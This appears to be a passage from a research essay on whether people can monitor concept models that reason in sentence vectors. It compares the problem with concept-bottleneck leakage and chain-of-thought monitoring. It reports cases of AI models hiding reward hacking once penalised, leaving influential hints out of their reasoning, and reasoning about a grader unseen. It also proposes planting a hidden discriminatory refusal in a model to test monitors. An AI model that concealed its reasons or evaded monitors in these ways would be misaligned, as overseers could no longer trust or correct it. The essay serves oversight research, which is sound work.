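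Current training does little to encourage concept models to hide information this way. When Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR-LLM, they used the vector of the true sentence as context for the next prediction, not the vector the model had just predicted. Anything extra in the predicted vector therefore went unused, and training did not reinforce it. SONAR-LLM's loss does not constrain directions that the decoder ignores, so whatever the model puts there could have accidental effects once it runs on its own predictions. The Large Concept Model's loss is more restrictive because it compares the whole vector with the encoder's. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final decision would be riskier, because it would reinforce hidden content that helped with the decision.

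A simple remedy is to decode each predicted sentence into words and encode it again before using it as context. Barrault and colleagues describe an earlier model, SentenceVAE, that has to do this. Applicants A and B would then get the same decision, because later predictions would depend only on the words. However, this requires an extra encoding for every sentence, and any decoding error becomes part of the context for later predictions.

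### What sentence vectors contain

An auditor can also read a vector without relying on a fluent decoder. Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *FLiP*, trained a linear map from a sentence vector $t$ to a probability for each of 100,000 words:

$$\theta = \mathrm{softmax}(b + ABt).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $b$ are learned. If a sentence has eight words, the auditor takes the eight most probable words and counts how many are correct. On English sentences from SONAR, the map recovered 77% of the words. A version with one matrix instead of the product $AB$ can express exactly the same maps but recovered only 59%. How much an auditor finds therefore depends on how the map was trained as well as on what the sentence vector contains.

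On English text from the European Parliament, a version of the map with half as many parameters recovered 69% of the words from SONAR vectors and about 60% from those of two other encoders, LaBSE and Gemini. In a test with Tamil translations, it recovered 69% of the English words from the English sentence's vector but only 49% from the translation's vector. An auditor who reads a multilingual model in English would therefore miss more when the conversation is in Tamil.

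A short list can leave out names. For a sentence about a man born in Brooklyn and raised on Staten Island, the top five words included "Brooklyn", "was" and "in", but "Staten" and "Island" appeared only when the list was extended to ten. The term $b$ favours common words whatever the vector contains, and removing it helped recover names. The list also has no word order, so it can't show whether the bank sued the customer or the customer sued the bank.

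*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) looked for broader concepts in the vectors of E5, an encoder for search engines. Its autoencoder described each vector with 32 active features out of 12,288 and accounted for 93% of the variance. Some features were easy to name, such as one for the critical reception of films and albums. Another responded to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all named Ajax. Switching off a feature for industrial safety in one search query moved the top result down to ninth place, so the search depended on that feature. But the 7% of the variance that the autoencoder missed could easily contain something as small as the trace of the address in the example above.

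Editing a SONAR vector can also change the decoded sentence in a chosen way. Shardlow trained a small network to turn the vectors of difficult sentences into those of simpler ones. On one test set, this lowered the reading level from grade 11.7 to 8.3, close to the 8.2 of human-written simplifications. Some meaning was lost, and the output had a BLEURT score of 0.59 against the human versions, compared with 0.73 for a language model's output. Like the other studies of sentence vectors, this one did not test how a concept model uses these vectors to predict the next sentence.

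### The precedent of concept bottleneck models

Researchers have tested readable intermediate concepts most thoroughly in concept bottleneck models, which mostly classify images. To identify a bird, such a model first gives a score to each of a list of named concepts, such as a black wing, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. If $x$ is the image, $\hat c$ the scores and $\hat y$ the predicted species, then

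$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

A person can read the scores and correct a wrong one, which changes the prediction. When designers train both steps together, the loss is $\lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_y$. The first term penalises wrong concept scores, the second penalises wrong predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first relative to the second.

#### How the scores leak

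*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studied a weakness called leakage, in which the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. In one example, the correct label is 1 if either of two concepts is present. When the first concept is absent, the model could score it 0.1 if the second is also absent and 0.4 if the second is present. A person would correctly read both scores as "absent", since both are below 0.5. But the second step could get the label from this score alone by checking whether it is above 0.25. When Parisini and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, the first concept's score did strongly predict both the label and the second concept.

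In medicine, a leak like this could be dangerous. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, and whose score for tumour grade also contains hidden signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) says that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model less accurate. It extends a test for leakage that uses irrelevant concepts. The tester picks the concepts least related to the label and trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the concepts' true values and the other from the model's scores for them. If the classifier trained on the scores predicts the label better, the scores are leaking.

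Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as the extra information that a concept's score gives about the label, compared with the concept's true value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this measure to four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.05. A concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector instead of a single score, scored 0.10, and a probabilistic design scored 0.11. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, and a low leakage score is worth little unless the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

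#### Which remedies have worked

The best-tested remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second step. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data where the concepts should have been useless, leaving accuracy at about 50%. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but dropped to near 50% with rounded ones. When the paper averaged several predictions per image, the leak appeared to return with unrounded predictions but not with rounded ones.

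Parisini and colleagues hold that leakage is impossible if designers round the scores and also train the two steps separately. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. Separate training may explain the disagreement. If both steps train together, a pattern of yes and no answers can still serve as a code, for example when the model marks an irrelevant concept as present only for one species. With separate training, the first step gets no reward for producing such a code.

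In the comparisons in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), rounding lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on bird photographs and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts, but learns which ones tend to occur together, as earrings and necklaces do. It scored 72.4% on the bird photographs and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. But all these models work from a list of concepts fixed in advance, and if the list leaves out something important, a model without leakage cannot use it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs add a bypass around the concepts, and that removing it can make the predictions substantially worse.

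For concept models that write text, decoding a vector into words and encoding them again would serve the same purpose as rounding. The Large Concept Model already keeps its encoder and decoder frozen, which resembles separate training. In other respects, a sentence vector is closer to the concept embeddings than to a list of yes-or-no answers, because its 1,024 continuous numbers can store extra information. The precedent suggests that leakage is likely if designers train everything together for performance, and that they can prevent much of it by accepting a narrower channel.

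### How this compares with reading a chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning without a decoder, and the tokens it reads are the same ones the model takes back as input. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

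The written reasoning can still leave out something that affected the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Claude Opus 4.8 also showed signs of reasoning about a grader without writing it down, as described earlier.

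Like a written chain of thought, decoded concept vectors can leave out the real reason for a decision. A model can predict "The applicant has a steady income" and then refuse the loan because of the address. The decoded text may also be a wrong or incomplete translation of the vectors, whereas a monitor reading a chain of thought sees the same words the model goes on to use. So replacing a written chain of thought with concept vectors would make monitoring harder, even with a good decoder. A concept model would still be easier to monitor than a network that reasons in activations nobody can decode.

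### Training against the monitor

If designers train a model to lower the monitor's score, the model can do so by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it and changing what the monitor reads. Training rewards both equally. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it often went on cheating but no longer mentioned it.

The same pressure on a concept stream would probably be worse, because a vector can change without changing the decoded sentence. Nobody seems to have tested this on a concept model. The strength of the effect would presumably depend on how easy the honest solution is to learn and how much freedom the vectors have. Re-encoding the words at each step would remove some of that freedom, but a model could still learn to choose innocent-sounding words.

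The reader can also change during training that doesn't involve a monitor. When Dragunov and colleagues let SONAR-LLM's training adjust the decoder, the loss fell by more than 10%. An auditor who used the original decoder on such a model might misread its vectors, which now suit the new decoder. It is safer to keep the monitor's score out of training and to check the monitor regularly with a second reader that was also kept out of training.

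### Tests for a stream that people can monitor

Designers who say that people can monitor their model's coarse stream should first show that the sentence decoded from each vector matches how the model uses that vector. They can run the model on a few hundred cases, decode every predicted vector into a sentence, re-encode the sentence, and substitute the result for the original vector. They then count how often the final decision changes. If it never changes in 300 cases, the true rate is probably below 1%. The cases should include many amounts, names and negations, where a small misreading matters most.

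Edits should then have the effects the sentences imply, as in the earlier proposal to swap Northfield for Southfield. The auditor should write down the expected effect of each edit before running the model. It is just as important to test edits that should do nothing, by looking for changes to a vector that leave its decoded sentence the same and checking whether any of them flips the decision. A change that flipped it would be a real case of applicant B.

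The most demanding test is to detect a harmful behavior that someone has planted. One team could train two models of similar ability, a concept model and a token-level model, to refuse applicants from a certain town while giving other reasons. A second team, which doesn't know about the behavior, would build a monitor for each model with the same budget. Both monitors should be set to raise false alarms equally often on models without the planted behavior, say in 1% of runs, because a monitor can catch more refusals just by flagging more runs. The concept stream helps only if its monitor catches more of the planted refusals than the monitor reading the token-level model's chain of thought. The concept-stream monitor should also catch more than one that reads only the concept model's final answers, since otherwise decoding the hidden vectors adds nothing.
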